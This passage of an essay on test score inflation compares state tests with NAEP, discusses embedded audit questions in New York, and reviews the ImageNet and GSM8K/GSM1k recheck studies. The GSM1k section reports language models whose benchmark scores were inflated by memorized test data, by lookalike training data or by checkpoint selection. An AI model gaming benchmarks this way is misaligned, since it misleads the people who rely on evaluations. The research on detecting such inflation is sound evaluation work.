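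States don't publish the size of their linking errors. Michaelides and Haertel's study of one state test implies a variance of about 0.002 for each link, and a two-year change involves two links, so the total is about 0.004. The August revision adds an estimate from the trends. Each grade has its own test, so linking errors should make scores in different grades of the same state appear to change by different amounts. The variance between grades was 0.00419 for changes on state tests and between 0.00037 and 0.00111 for true NAEP changes. Subtracting leaves between 0.0031 and 0.0038 for linking error, close to the 0.004 from the single-state study.

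Allowing for an error variance of 0.003 to 0.004 in state trends since 2015 lowers their estimated reliability from 0.99 to between 0.49 and 0.61, not much better than NAEP's. It also raises the estimated correlation between true changes in state and NAEP scores from 0.58 to between 0.74 and 0.83.

The subtraction assumes that true gains differ between grades as little on state tests as on NAEP, which may be wrong. If schools coach fourth-graders more than fifth-graders, the estimate of linking error will include the resulting difference. True changes between states vary about three times as much on state tests as on NAEP, even after the correction. If the same were true between grades, the linking error would have a variance of roughly 0.001 to 0.003 and the correlation would be between 0.62 and 0.74. The two tests therefore probably agree better than the uncorrected 0.58 suggests, but 0.83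 looks too high.

In the first version, reardon and colleagues were less definite about this. They gave correlations of 0.47 since 2009 and 0.61 since 2015, and noted that the second could be as high as 0.87 if the linking error variance was 0.004. They estimated NAEP's reliability at 0.49 and 0.38 for the same periods. The revised figures differ partly because the revision uses every state, including those without a usable state trend, to estimate the spread of NAEP changes.

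### The transfer slope

A correlation describes how closely two sets of gains go together, but someone who sees a large state gain wants to know how large a NAEP gain to expect. The transfer slope is the extra NAEP gain expected for each extra unit of measured state gain. It equals the covariance divided by the total variance of the measured state changes, which is about 0.0080 once their small sampling error is included:

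$$\text{transfer slope} = \frac{0.00210}{0.0080} = 0.26$$

Suppose a state reports a gain of 0.14, which is 0.111 above the average state gain of 0.029. Its predicted NAEP change is then 0.26 × 0.111 = 0.029 above the NAEP average of −0.018, or 0.011. Subtracting only the average gap between state and NAEP gains, 0.047, would give a prediction of 0.093. The prediction of 0.011 has a typical error of 0.033, so the true NAEP change could plausibly be between −0.05 and 0.08. With the variances from the first version, the slope is 0.22 and the predicted gain is 0.014.

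The transfer ratio in this example is 0.011 / 0.14, or 0.08, because it includes the average gap between the tests. The slope excludes that gap and compares states with each other. If one state's state test gain is 0.10 larger than another's, its NAEP gain will be about 0.026 larger on average.

Some of the 74% of each extra state point that does not appear on NAEP is linking error rather than inflation. This error affects the measured state gain but is unrelated to coaching. The slope of 0.26 describes measured state gains, which already include the error. If true state gains could be observed, the slope would be steeper, between 0.43 and 0.54 for an error variance of 0.003 to 0.004. Roughly half of a true extra gain on the state test would therefore appear on NAEP.

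The slope also differs by subject and grade. The figures below cover the periods since 2015 and are not corrected for linking error. The slopes are calculated from the published variances.

| Subject and grade | State gain minus NAEP gain | Correlation | Transfer slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, grade 4 | 0.026 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Mathematics, grade 8 | 0.041 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Reading, grade 4 | 0.062 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
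| Reading, grade 8 | 0.060 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

Fourth-grade mathematics has the smallest gap and the steepest slope. Dee and Jacob also found their clearest NAEP gains in that grade and subject when they studied the No Child Left Behind law. Reading gains carry over to NAEP less well, which may be partly because many states test "English language arts", which can include skills that NAEP's reading test leaves out.

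The slope also varied over time. It was between 0.10 and 0.17 in the three periods before 2015, then 0.21, 0.33 and 0.23 in the three since. A single slope such as 0.26 is a reasonable first guess for a new case, though the actual slope may differ.

### When a biased score beats an unbiased one

The measured NAEP change is unbiased by definition here, because the aim is to estimate the true NAEP change. For the periods since 2015, however, it is a less accurate estimate of a state's true change than the average change across states.

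| Estimate of a state's true NAEP change | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Measured state gain | 0.087 |
| Measured state gain minus the average gap | 0.074 |
| Measured NAEP change | 0.047 |
| Average NAEP change, the same for every state | 0.040 |
| State gain, shrunk | 0.033 |
| NAEP change, shrunk | 0.031 |
| Both together, shrunk | 0.027 |

The rows for the average change and the shrunk NAEP change follow from the published variances. Reardon and colleagues report the other rows. The average change is a better estimate of the true change than the measured NAEP change, because true changes usually lie within about 0.040 of the average, while the measured change is typically off by 0.047.

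Shrinking starts from the average and moves part of the way toward the measurement, with a smaller step for a noisier measurement. A state with a measured NAEP change of 0.08 is 0.098 above the average. Reliability is about 0.43 for a typical state, so shrinking keeps 43% of that distance and gives an estimate of 0.024. The prediction of 0.011 from a state gain of 0.14 was also a shrunk estimate, and the share kept was the transfer slope, 0.26.

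reardon and colleagues stress that shrunk state trends can be more accurate than NAEP itself. That is correct, but the comparison is with NAEP changes that nobody has shrunk. When both are shrunk, NAEP is slightly ahead, at 0.031 against 0.033. Most of the advantage comes from shrinking rather than from any superiority of the state tests. And the shrinking depends on NAEP, because without it there would be no estimate of the average NAEP change or of the slope.

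The best estimate uses both tests, because their errors are largely unrelated. The published variances imply that one should keep about 33% of the distance between the measured NAEP change and its average and add about 18% of the distance between the state gain and its average. If a state gained 0.14 on its own test and 0.04 on NAEP, the estimate is

$$-0.018 + 0.33 \times 0.058 + 0.18 \times 0.111 = 0.021$$

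This is lower than either measured gain because NAEP scores fell in the average state, and a state with two above-average results probably had some luck on both tests.

Shrinking estimates toward the average makes them more accurate overall, but it understates the gains of the states that improved most. If a state's true NAEP change is 0.09 above average, the estimate from its state test will on average be only 0.03 above, and the estimate from both tests about 0.05 above. Similarly, shrinking a noisy audit score toward the average of earlier models would understate the quality of an unusually good reward model.

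### Predicting years that the model had not seen

The errors in the table apply only if the averages, the gap and the slope stay the same. To test whether they do, the researchers fitted the model to two of the three periods since 2015 and predicted NAEP changes in the third from state tests alone. They report a typical error of 0.030 for 2022–24, 0.048 for 2015–17 and 0.057 for 2017–19. They describe the last two as only slightly larger than NAEP's own error. That is fair for 2015–17, when NAEP's error was 0.046, but in 2017–19 NAEP's error was 0.043, so the prediction error was about a third larger.

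Predictions for 2017–19 were off partly because NAEP scores fell by an average of 0.035, more than in either of the other periods, while state scores still rose by 0.019. A model fitted to the other years would have predicted a smaller fall. State results alone cannot show that the gap has widened, so the relationship between state and NAEP gains needs regular checking against new NAEP data.

The Stanford Education Data Archive, which puts school and district results from different states on a common scale, has already used this method to estimate each state's 2025 NAEP score from the past relationship between state and NAEP trends. It normally fills in years without NAEP by averaging the results from the years on either side, but the 2026 results were not yet available.

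### Why the model cannot measure inflation

As in Texas, the gap of 0.05 could come from inflation or from differences in what the tests cover. The model includes no data about individual questions or teaching, so its estimates can't show which. Either could also explain a correlation below 1 and the greater spread of state gains.

NAEP may also put some pressure on states. Ho and Polikoff call it "low-stakes, but not no-stakes", because people compare its published state results. If some states prepare for NAEP, the gap between their state test gains and their NAEP gains understates the inflation on their own tests.

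An earlier study, *Discrepancies Between Score Trends from NAEP and State Tests* (Ho, 2007), found a larger gap across 82 trends from 26 states between 2003 and 2005. State scores rose by an average of 0.115 standard deviations and NAEP scores by 0.031, a gap of 0.08. The state trend was more positive in 62 cases, including 21 in which the state score rose while the NAEP score fell. Of the four combinations of subject and grade, only fourth-grade mathematics had no statistically significant gap, which fits the later results.

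Ho estimated how often a randomly chosen pupil from 2005 would outscore one from 2003, and converted this to standard deviations. The average state test gain was 0.115 standard deviations, which means the 2005 pupil would score higher 53.2% of the time. The NAEP gain was 0.031, or 50.9% of the time. Ho avoided a common measure, the change in the percentage of pupils who pass, because it depends on where the pass mark is. In Arizona, the change in the percentage passing NAEP fourth-grade reading ranged from a rise of 1 percentage point to a fall of 2, depending on which of NAEP's three marks was used.

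The gap may have been larger in 2003–05 because the No Child Left Behind law had only recently raised the stakes. Theories of score inflation predict the largest gaps in the first years of a new test, while teachers are learning what to expect. The later data give this prediction little support. Many states introduced new tests around 2015, yet the gap was 0.036 in 2015–17, smaller than the 0.055 in 2017–19 and the 0.049 in 2022–24. These differences could be due to chance, though, and the law had changed too.

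Ho warned against assuming that one trend is true and the other false, and compared the two tests to children who are not twins and need not be the same height. But Ho also cited two attempts to explain the gaps by sorting state questions into NAEP's content categories, one for California alone. Neither fully explained them, though both found the state questions hard to classify because their writers had followed different specifications.

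## Audit questions placed inside New York's state tests

When state scores rise faster than NAEP scores, it is hard to tell inflation from ordinary differences between two tests by different organizations. In *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, Koretz and Béguin (2010) proposed putting the audit inside the high-stakes test instead. A few extra questions would cover the same subject but avoid the patterns that teachers have learned to expect. If pupils did worse on these than on the ordinary questions, that would suggest inflation.

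The proposal is meant to avoid several practical problems with separate audit tests. NAEP covers only three grades, doesn't run every year, and isn't scored on the same scale as a state's test. Pupils may try less hard on a test that doesn't count. States may exclude different pupils from the two tests, and the sample of schools can change between years. A new audit test would solve only some of these problems. With audit questions inside the state test, the same pupils answer both kinds of question on the same day, and they have no reason to try less hard on the audit questions as long as they can't identify them.

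### What goes into a test score

The design rests on a framework that Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton published in 2001. It treats a test as a collection of performance elements, a deliberately loose term for anything that affects either the score or what people conclude from it. Solving an equation is an element, and so is being comfortable with multiple-choice questions. If the score ζ depends on performance on the elements π₁, π₂ and so on, the weight of element i in the score is the partial derivative

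$$\lambda_i = \frac{\partial \zeta}{\partial \pi_i}$$

An element's test weight is how fast the score rises when performance on that element improves and everything else stays the same. Its inference weight is its importance to the target. Nobody can write the inference weights down exactly, because people rarely spell out what they want a score to tell them. Inflation becomes possible wherever the two sets of weights differ. Because tests are short, they always leave out many elements that matter to the target. Other elements affect the score but don't matter to the target.

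Suppose a mathematics score gives a weight of 0.5 to computation, 0.3 to word problems and 0.2 to familiarity with the test's layout. The target gives 0.3 to computation, 0.3 to word problems and 0.4 to reading graphs, which the test leaves out. A teacher moves time from graphs to computation, so pupils improve by 10 points on computation and get 5 points worse at graphs. The score rises by 0.5 × 10 = 5 points, but the target rises by only 0.3 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 1. In this example of reallocation, the pupils really are 10 points better at computation, but it is a mistake to treat a total that gives computation so much weight as a measure of mathematics.

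Coaching can also distort the result for a single element. Koretz and Béguin cite a commercial guide to the Massachusetts tenth-grade test. Questions on the Pythagorean theorem generally have whole-number answers, so the guide tells pupils to use the "popular Pythagorean ratios", 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, and their multiples. A pupil who has only memorized these can find that a right triangle with short sides of 6 and 8 has a hypotenuse of 10, but can't solve one with short sides of 4 and 6, where the hypotenuse is √52, or about 7.2. The test would overstate this pupil's grasp of the theorem even if the theorem were all it was meant to measure.

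Some coaching teaches real mathematics. The same guide teaches that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, because this rule often appears on the test. The rule is true and useful, but so are many related geometry facts that happen not to be tested.

When little depends on the scores, unequal weights do limited harm. Pupils who are good at the tested parts of a subject tend to be good at the rest, so a small sample of questions represents the whole fairly well. Preparing pupils for the tested parts breaks that link. *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) points out that ordinary validity checks can miss the resulting inflation because they rely on correlations between tests. If every pupil's score goes up by 10 unearned points, the correlation with an audit test doesn't change. In Kentucky, the correlations between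 high-stakes and audit scores stayed stable while the state's scores became severely inflated.

### Predictable questions in New York

Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz compared several years of mathematics tests in New York and Massachusetts. Over three years, New York's eighth-grade test covered 58% of the state's standards, the official list of what pupils should learn, while the Massachusetts test for the same grade covered 90%. New York also tested some standards far more often than others. In the program's first four years, it tested one algebra standard, on angles formed by parallel and intersecting lines, six times, but never tested another, on representing numerical information arithmetically, algebraically and graphically.

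The questions on a given standard were often alike as well. Koretz describes 12 questions on applying percentages to things like taxes and sale prices. In 11 of them, pupils got a starting amount and a percentage and had to multiply the two, sometimes then adding the result to the starting amount or subtracting it. Four of five questions on scientific notation showed four numbers with base 10 and asked for the largest. Pupils could answer these without knowing what an exponent is if a teacher told them to pick the number with the biggest exponent and, in a tie, the one with the biggest number in front.

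Test makers reuse similar questions because adapting an old question is cheaper than inventing one, and unfamiliar questions can bring protests from parents and teachers. Similar questions also make it easier to compare one year's results with the next. Koretz complains that the field has worked hard on the precision that similarity brings but paid little attention to the bias. Pupils seem to have benefited from the predictability, since Jennings and Bearak found larger gains on questions about standards that had carried more weight in earlier years.

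Koretz and Béguin propose two kinds of audit question, one for each kind of gap. A content audit item tests part of the target that the ordinary questions leave out, such as the neglected algebra standard. A style audit item tests the same content as an ordinary question without its recurring surface features. For the Pythagorean theorem, it could be a question that allows a calculator and has an answer that isn't a whole number. Auditors can write both kinds for reward models.

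There is some evidence that surface features matter. Morley, Bridgeman and Lawless studied variants of mathematics questions from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Test takers generally did better on questions that matched others in both content and style than on questions that matched only in content. Questions that matched only in style were harder than either. Koretz and Béguin suggest that the familiar look may have distracted people from what they were being asked, though the different content could by itself have made those questions harder.

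People have to agree on the target, meaning what the test should measure, before they write audit questions. A panel convened by NAEP's governing board argued in 2001 that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, because differences in format and difficulty could explain any remaining difference in gains. That rule would have confirmed Kentucky's mathematics gains in the 1990s, although they were about four times as large as the gains on NAEP. Koretz and Béguin reply that format is usually not part of what people want to measure. If pupils can do a sum only in the state's format, their state score is misleading about whether they can do the sum. This seems right for format, but someone still has to decide whether the target includes topics that are in NAEP's framework but not in a state's standards.

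### Early or late audit questions

Audit questions could go into a test from its first year or join it later. The choice matters because of how states compare results over time. Many testing programs use a formula for the probability that a pupil of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty β:

$$P = \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\theta - \beta)}}$$

Here γ is the chance of a lucky guess and α is how sharply the question separates stronger pupils from weaker ones. Without γ and α, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, with a pupil and a question in place of two answers. If γ = 0.25 and α = 1, a pupil whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly. If that chance later rises to 68%, either the pupil's ability has gone up by 0.3 or the question has become 0.3 easier. We can't tell which from the pupil's answers alone, because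 the formula contains only the difference between ability and difficulty.

States get around this by assuming that the linking questions they repeat from year to year stay equally difficult. Coaching makes that assumption false, because the linking questions become easier for pupils who have practiced similar ones. The state then mistakes the change for higher ability and builds the inflation into the scale. Keeping the linking questions secret is not enough, because they usually resemble the published ones.

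Including audit questions from the first year solves the problem because designers can measure their difficulty together with that of the linking questions before anyone has prepared for the test. If the linking questions later become easier relative to the audit questions, the size of the shift estimates inflation. But the designers have to guess which patterns teachers will exploit, and many patterns become visible only after two or three years. Teachers also see the audit questions from the start and can prepare for them. Koretz and Béguin describe five designs that handle this trade-off differently.

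| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One set of audit questions from the first year | A clean baseline on a common scale | Designers must guess the patterns, and teachers can learn the audit questions |
| Several sets from the first year, in rotation | The same baseline, with less risk that teachers learn the questions | Designers still have to guess the patterns |
| Audit questions added after two or more years | Designers can target patterns that teachers really use | No baseline, so earlier inflation can't be measured directly |
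| One set at the start and another later | A baseline and better targeting | Takes up more of the test, and the first set must stay free of inflation |
| A later set, calibrated on pupils in another state or district | Better targeting and a common scale | Expensive, and the outside pupils may try less or have a different curriculum |

The last design depends on pupils who have not prepared for the test. They answer both ordinary and audit questions, which shows how hard each kind is without coaching. But their schools have little to gain, and the pupils know that the results don't count. Koretz and Béguin mention a high-school field test in which most pupils left difficult open-ended questions blank. If pupils skip open-ended audit questions too, those questions will look harder than they are, and the audit will underestimate inflation.

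Koretz and Béguin expected the third design, in which audit questions are introduced late and have no baseline, to be among the most common. It can still show whether scores are more inflated in some groups than in others. Suppose pupils answer 70% of the ordinary questions correctly and 55% of the audit questions. The 15-point gap alone doesn't show inflation, because the audit questions may just be harder. Now suppose the gap is 20 points in schools where scores have risen fastest and 12 points elsewhere. Pupils in all the schools answered the same questions, so extra difficulty should add about the same amount to both gaps, and subtracting one from the other removes it. The remaining 8 points suggest more inflation in the fast-rising schools. The subtraction also removes any inflation that affects all schools equally, so this method can't measure total inflation.

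Koretz and Barron had already tried a version of this in Kentucky, whose state test reused some questions. They checked whether new questions were harder, relative to reused ones, in schools with larger gains. They found no such relationship in reading and a modest one in three of four comparisons in mathematics. The new questions resembled the old ones, so coaching may have helped students with both, which would have hidden part of the effect.

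Anyone with a copy of an old reward model can run it on a new audit test. This gives auditors of reward models an advantage over auditors of state tests, who cannot give today's questions to the fourth-graders of ten years ago.

### Three trials in New York

New York was a good place to test audit questions because its scores were already known to be inflated. The state's average eighth-grade mathematics score rose nearly seven times as much in the first three years of its testing program as its NAEP score did over the four years spanning that period. The state's education commissioner and the chancellor of its Board of Regents said publicly that the results were misleading and promised less predictable tests. In *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016) therefore ran three mathematics trials in grades 4, 7 and 8 to find out whether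 audit questions could detect inflation, rather than to measure how much there was.

The researchers first sorted the state's past questions by standard and year to find patterns. They then chose four kinds of audit questions. The first covered material in NAEP's or Massachusetts's framework that New York's standards left out, and the second covered New York standards that the state had never tested. The third went slightly beyond the wording of a narrow standard. The fourth changed a detail or way of presenting a problem that past questions usually repeated. For example, a standard might cover several ways of moving or resizing a shape when the state had only tested rotations. Most audit questions came from published tests, including NAEP and the Massachusetts and Pennsylvania state tests.

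The trials had different strengths:

- The field-test trial used a separate statewide session for trying out new questions. Each test form (a version of the test) contained six audit questions. The samples were small, and pupils may not have tried hard.
- The live-test trial put audit questions into the real state test. The samples were large and the test counted, but each pupil saw at most four audit questions.
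- The new-standards trial took advantage of a change by the state, which had lengthened its tests and added questions on standards it had never tested before. Koretz and colleagues treated these as the audit questions. This gave them very large samples and more audit questions per pupil, but they had no say in what the questions were.

For each pupil, they subtracted the share of audit questions answered correctly from the share of ordinary questions. In simplified form,

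$$\text{gap} = \text{inflation} + \text{difference in difficulty} + \text{noise}$$

None of the trials had a baseline from before the testing program began, so the difference in difficulty was unknown and the researchers had to compare groups. Their most important comparison involved "bubble" pupils, who had scored up to three points below the "Proficient" cutoff the year before. Schools had the most to gain from coaching these pupils, since a small improvement would raise them to "Proficient". Earlier studies had found that such pupils made extra progress on high-stakes tests but not on low-stakes ones.

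In fourth grade, seven of the eight forms gave usable results, and the gap was larger for bubble pupils on all seven. On six of them, a difference that large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. Schools with more bubble pupils also had larger gaps in the live-test and new-standards trials, and the relationship was statistically significant on three of four forms. The field-test trial showed no consistent pattern between schools. Poverty had a weaker effect. In the new-standards trial, the gap was larger for poor pupils, but by only about a third as much as for bubble pupils.

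Audit questions on material outside New York's standards generally produced the weakest results. This may be because schools had little reason to teach that material to anyone, so bubble pupils had missed no more of it than other pupils had.

Many of the audit questions for older pupils didn't work. On most seventh-grade forms they were barely harder than the ordinary questions, although removing a familiar pattern should have made them harder for coached pupils. The researchers also replaced several eighth-grade questions after the field test. They had made many audit questions only slightly different from ordinary ones so that they wouldn't be harder for unrelated reasons, and they acknowledge that the differences may have been too small.

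One failure in the new-standards trial has a more encouraging explanation. In one of the two upper grades, pupils' results on the audit and ordinary questions were closely related and differed little on average. The ordinary questions had become harder that year, and far fewer pupils scored near the top. The state had probably made the whole test less predictable, which would leave little inflation for the audit questions to detect.

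### How noisy the gaps were

For individual pupils, the gaps were almost entirely noise. Their reliability, the share of the variation that reflects real differences between pupils, reached 0.10 on five of the eight fourth-grade forms and on only two forms in grades 7 and 8 combined. The researchers set aside any form with a reliability below 0.05.

Having only four or six audit questions is part of the reason, but subtraction makes it worse. If the two parts of the test have equally spread scores, then

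$$\text{reliability of the gap} = \frac{\text{average reliability of the parts} - \text{correlation}}{1 - \text{correlation}}$$

If the ordinary part has a reliability of 0.90, the short audit part has a reliability of 0.40, and the correlation between them is 0.60, then the gap between a pupil's two scores has a reliability of (0.65 − 0.60) / 0.40, or about 0.13. Pupils who do well on one part tend to do well on the other, so subtracting the scores cancels most of the real differences between pupils but keeps the measurement error from both parts.

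The noise matters less for averages over many pupils, so the fourth-grade comparisons could still succeed. But it makes the reported effects look smaller, because the researchers expressed them in standard deviations of the measured gap. With a reliability of 0.10, the standard deviation of the true gap is only 0.32 times that of the measured gap (the square root of 0.10). An effect of 0.1 standard deviations of the measured gap would then be about 0.3 standard deviations of the true gap.

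Excluding the noisiest forms overstates the success rate, because those forms had few significant results. Audit questions seem to have worked well in fourth grade but unreliably in the other two grades.

Even the fourth-grade result has another possible explanation. The comparison assumes that any extra difficulty in the audit questions affects all groups equally. Koretz and colleagues think this is reasonable because many audit questions differed from ordinary ones only in incidental details. But the fourth-grade audit questions were harder overall, and harder questions don't lower everyone's results equally. Under the formula above, with no guessing and α = 1, a pupil has a 62% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty is 0.5 below their ability and a 38% chance on one 0.5 above it, a gap of 24 points. A pupil whose ability is 2.5 higher has chances of 95% and 88% on the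 same two questions, a gap of only 7 points. Bubble pupils could therefore show larger gaps than the best pupils without any coaching. Comparing bubble pupils with those just above the "Proficient" mark would be a better test, because the two groups are about equally able but schools have less reason to coach the second.

### Criticisms and alternatives

Sinharay, Haberman and Zwick (2010), in *Issues With Self-Monitoring Assessments*, responded to the proposal in the same journal a few months later. Among other subjects, their comment discusses cheating and computerized adaptive testing, in which a computer chooses each pupil's next question based on earlier answers. Koretz and Béguin say only that audit questions might catch some kinds of cheating. Audit questions should work if pupils have seen the ordinary questions in advance, because only scores on the ordinary questions would rise.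 They would fail if a teacher corrected the whole answer sheet, because scores on both kinds of question would rise. Adaptive tests draw on a large pool of questions, which makes memorizing them harder, but coaching would still raise scores if the whole pool shared a format.

In 2009, the economist Eric Hanushek suggested creating a large question bank and giving each pupil a random selection from it. If the bank covered all the relevant material, schools could see it beforehand, since teaching to the test would then mean teaching the subject. This would address reallocation, but addressing coaching would also require the questions to vary in style. Koretz and Béguin consider it impractical to make a whole test unpredictable, because it would require many new questions and make scores harder to compare across years.

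Another economist, Derek Neal, proposed two separate tests. One would determine rewards for teachers and vary in content and format from year to year, with no attempt to keep a common scale. The other would be a conventional test for tracking pupils' progress, with no consequences for teachers. Koretz calls this intriguing but sees several problems. Testing time would roughly double. The tests would need to cover similar material to be acceptable, but the more similar they were, the more preparation for one would affect the other. The tracking test also might not stay low-stakes, since the 1991 study found inflation in a district that imposed no formal sanctions.

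Koretz also acknowledges problems with his own proposal. Nobody knows how different an audit question should be from the usual ones. Coaching may still work if the changes are small, but large changes may alter what the question measures. More audit questions would make the results more reliable but the test longer. Estimates for a single school may be too noisy to use, even if those for groups of schools are sound.

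Incentives are another obstacle. Everyone in the school system wants scores to rise, and an audit can only leave the reported gains as they are or make them look smaller. Koretz and Béguin conclude that such audits will need either a change in policy or an independent organization with no stake in the gains.

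## ImageNet, GSM8K and MATH-500 checked with newly built questions

Machine-learning researchers have checked several famous public tests by giving new questions to old and current models, with quite different results.

### ImageNet rebuilt by the original recipe

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For most of the 2010s, researchers judged image classifiers by how many of its test photographs they labeled correctly, and kept tuning new models against the same photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set of 10,000 photographs to check whether this tuning had inflated the scores.

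The researchers followed the original procedure closely. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from around the same years. They then showed paid online workers grids of 48 photographs and asked them to pick those that belonged to a given category. The share of workers who pick a photograph is its selection frequency, and they chose new photographs whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals.

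Every model did worse on the new photographs, by between 10 and 14 points. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and a straight line predicts the new scores well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2$$

The transfer slope was 1.11, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 1.19, so a model that scored 10 points higher than another on the old photographs scored about 11 points higher on the new ones.

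AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, scored 56.5% on the old photographs and 44.0% on the new ones. PNASNet, the best model on the old test, scored 82.9% and 72.2%. PNASNet's lead over AlexNet was therefore 26.4 points on the old test and 28.2 on the new, which gives a transfer ratio of 28.2 / 26.4, or 1.07. Both models lost a similar number of points on the new photographs (12.5 for AlexNet and 10.7 for PNASNet), so subtracting one score from the other mostly cancels the loss.

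The old ranking was less reliable for models with similar scores. PNASNet beat NASNet, a similar model, by 0.4 points on the old test, but the two tied on the new one.

### A lower level and a lost gain

Recht and colleagues split the drop in a model's score into inflation, a difference in difficulty and chance, the same three parts as the gap between ordinary and audit questions in New York. With 10,000 photographs, chance moves a score by only about 1 point either way. Researchers can separate inflation from difficulty by comparing the drops of a series of models, but not from one model's drop alone. If tuning had inflated the scores, later models should have lost more, because their developers had built on years of earlier tuning, but they lost slightly less.

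The researchers also made two more test sets from the same pool, using photographs that more of the workers had picked. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the matched set, 3.2 points lower on photographs that at least 70% of workers had picked, and 2.1 points higher on the most-picked photographs. All three sets had correct labels. A careful team following a documented recipe could therefore change average accuracy by about 14 points just by choosing which photographs to keep.

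Logan Engstrom and colleagues reanalyzed the matching in 2020 and traced most of the drop to noise in the selection frequencies. Only about ten workers judged each photograph, so some hard photographs got high frequencies by luck and were included. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

A slope above 1 is weaker evidence against inflation than it looks, because harder questions can widen the differences between good models. Recht and colleagues give a simple model of this. If a classifier has skill s, and the difficulty of the photographs has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

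$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. AlexNet's scores of 56.5% and 44.0% correspond to 0.16 and −0.15 inside the brackets, a shift of −0.31. PNASNet's old score corresponds to 0.95. If the new photographs are harder by the same amount for both models, PNASNet should get Φ(0.64), or about 74%. Without any inflation, then, we should expect a transfer ratio of about 1.13. The actual ratio of 1.07 falls a little short. The shortfall is under 2 points, and chance or a wider spread of difficulty could explain it, but on a harder test a ratio of exactly 1 could hide some inflation.

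The slope also can't reveal inflation that adds the same number of points to every model, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge. Such uniform inflation seems unlikely for ImageNet, since developers had much less time to tune the earliest models.

Lower scores on a new test are not evidence of inflation, since the new questions may be harder. For example, lower scores on RewardBench 2, a newly built and harder successor to RewardBench, don't show that the old scores were inflated. A smaller gain on the new test than on the old one may be evidence of inflation, if chance and differences in content or difficulty can't explain it.

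### GSM1k, a copy of GSM8K

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) modeled *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* on the ImageNet study. They hired people to write 1,205 problems like those in GSM8K, without help from language models, and called the new set GSM1k.

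To make the two sets equally hard, they matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. People asked to find the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. A comparison using models that predate GSM8K is limited evidence of equal difficulty, because one of those models, GPT-2 XL, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set.

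The largest drop was 8.0 points, for Yi-6B-Chat, which went from 43.7% to 35.7%. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models scored lower in almost every size and version. Phi-2 lost 6.3 points, and Math-Shepherd, a mathematics model built on Mistral-7B, lost 7.2. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern less consistently. The leading models of the time lost little or nothing. GPT-4o lost 0.2 points and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 0.5, while Claude 3 Opus scored 2.2 points higher on the new problems.

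Comparing models with similar GSM8K scores helps test whether GSM1k is slightly harder, but not by enough to affect the strongest models. Phi-2 and the much larger Llama-2-70B scored 56.6% and 55.2% on GSM8K. On GSM1k, Phi-2 fell to 50.4%, while Llama-2-70B fell only to 54.4%. A general difference in difficulty should have affected both about equally.

The drops depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues normally showed each model five worked examples from GSM8K's training set. When they used other examples and a different answer format, Math-Shepherd's drop was still 7.4 points, but Phi-2's shrank from 6.3 to 3.4 and Llama-3-8B's from 5.4 to 1.3. They conclude that the general trend holds, which seems right for Math-Shepherd and Yi-6B-Chat but too strong for Llama-3-8B.

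The table compares pairs of models using Recht and colleagues' ImageNet scores and Zhang and colleagues' scores with the normal prompt.

| Models compared | Public test | New test | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet and PNASNet, ImageNet | 56.5 and 82.9 | 44.0 and 72.2 | 1.07 |
| Mistral-7B and Math-Shepherd, GSM8K | 39.1 and 82.6 | 36.4 and 75.4 | 0.90 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and Math-Shepherd, GSM8K | 76.0 and 82.6 | 75.0 and 75.4 | 0.06 |

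ImageNet has the largest drops but no lost gain. Math-Shepherd's extra training made Mistral-7B much better at word problems, since 39.0 of the 43.5 points carried over to the new questions. The missing 4.5 points are uncertain, with a standard error of about 2.5. But someone who chose Math-Shepherd over GPT-3.5 Turbo for its 6.6-point lead would have gained almost nothing. A few points of inflation matter little in a 40-point gain but can account for nearly all of a 6-point gain, and leaderboard comparisons usually involve differences closer to the smaller size.

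### Signs of memorization

To test whether GSM8K problems had leaked into training data, Zhang and colleagues measured how likely each model was to generate the test set word for word. Models more likely to do so tended to have larger score drops on GSM1k, with a rank correlation of 0.36. The researchers report 0.36 as a squared correlation in the abstract but as the correlation itself in the analysis. If the analysis is correct, memorization accounts for only about 13% of the variation in rank.

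Leaked test questions don't fully explain which models' scores dropped. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, even though it gave the test set a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a reward model, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this reward model may have passed on information about correct GSM8K reasoning even if the language model never saw the problems. The Llemma models' scores hardly dropped, although they gave the test set a high probability and their open training data contains a few GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues also mention that developers can inflate a score without any leak by collecting training data that resembles the benchmark or by choosing the checkpoint that does best on it.

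The leading models may have kept their scores on the new questions because their developers filtered training data more carefully, or because a strong enough model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score didn't drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

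We can learn little about current models from GSM1k. The best models scored above 95% on GSM8K by mid-2024, and Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, after which developers could train on it too.

### Qwen2.5 improves on random rewards

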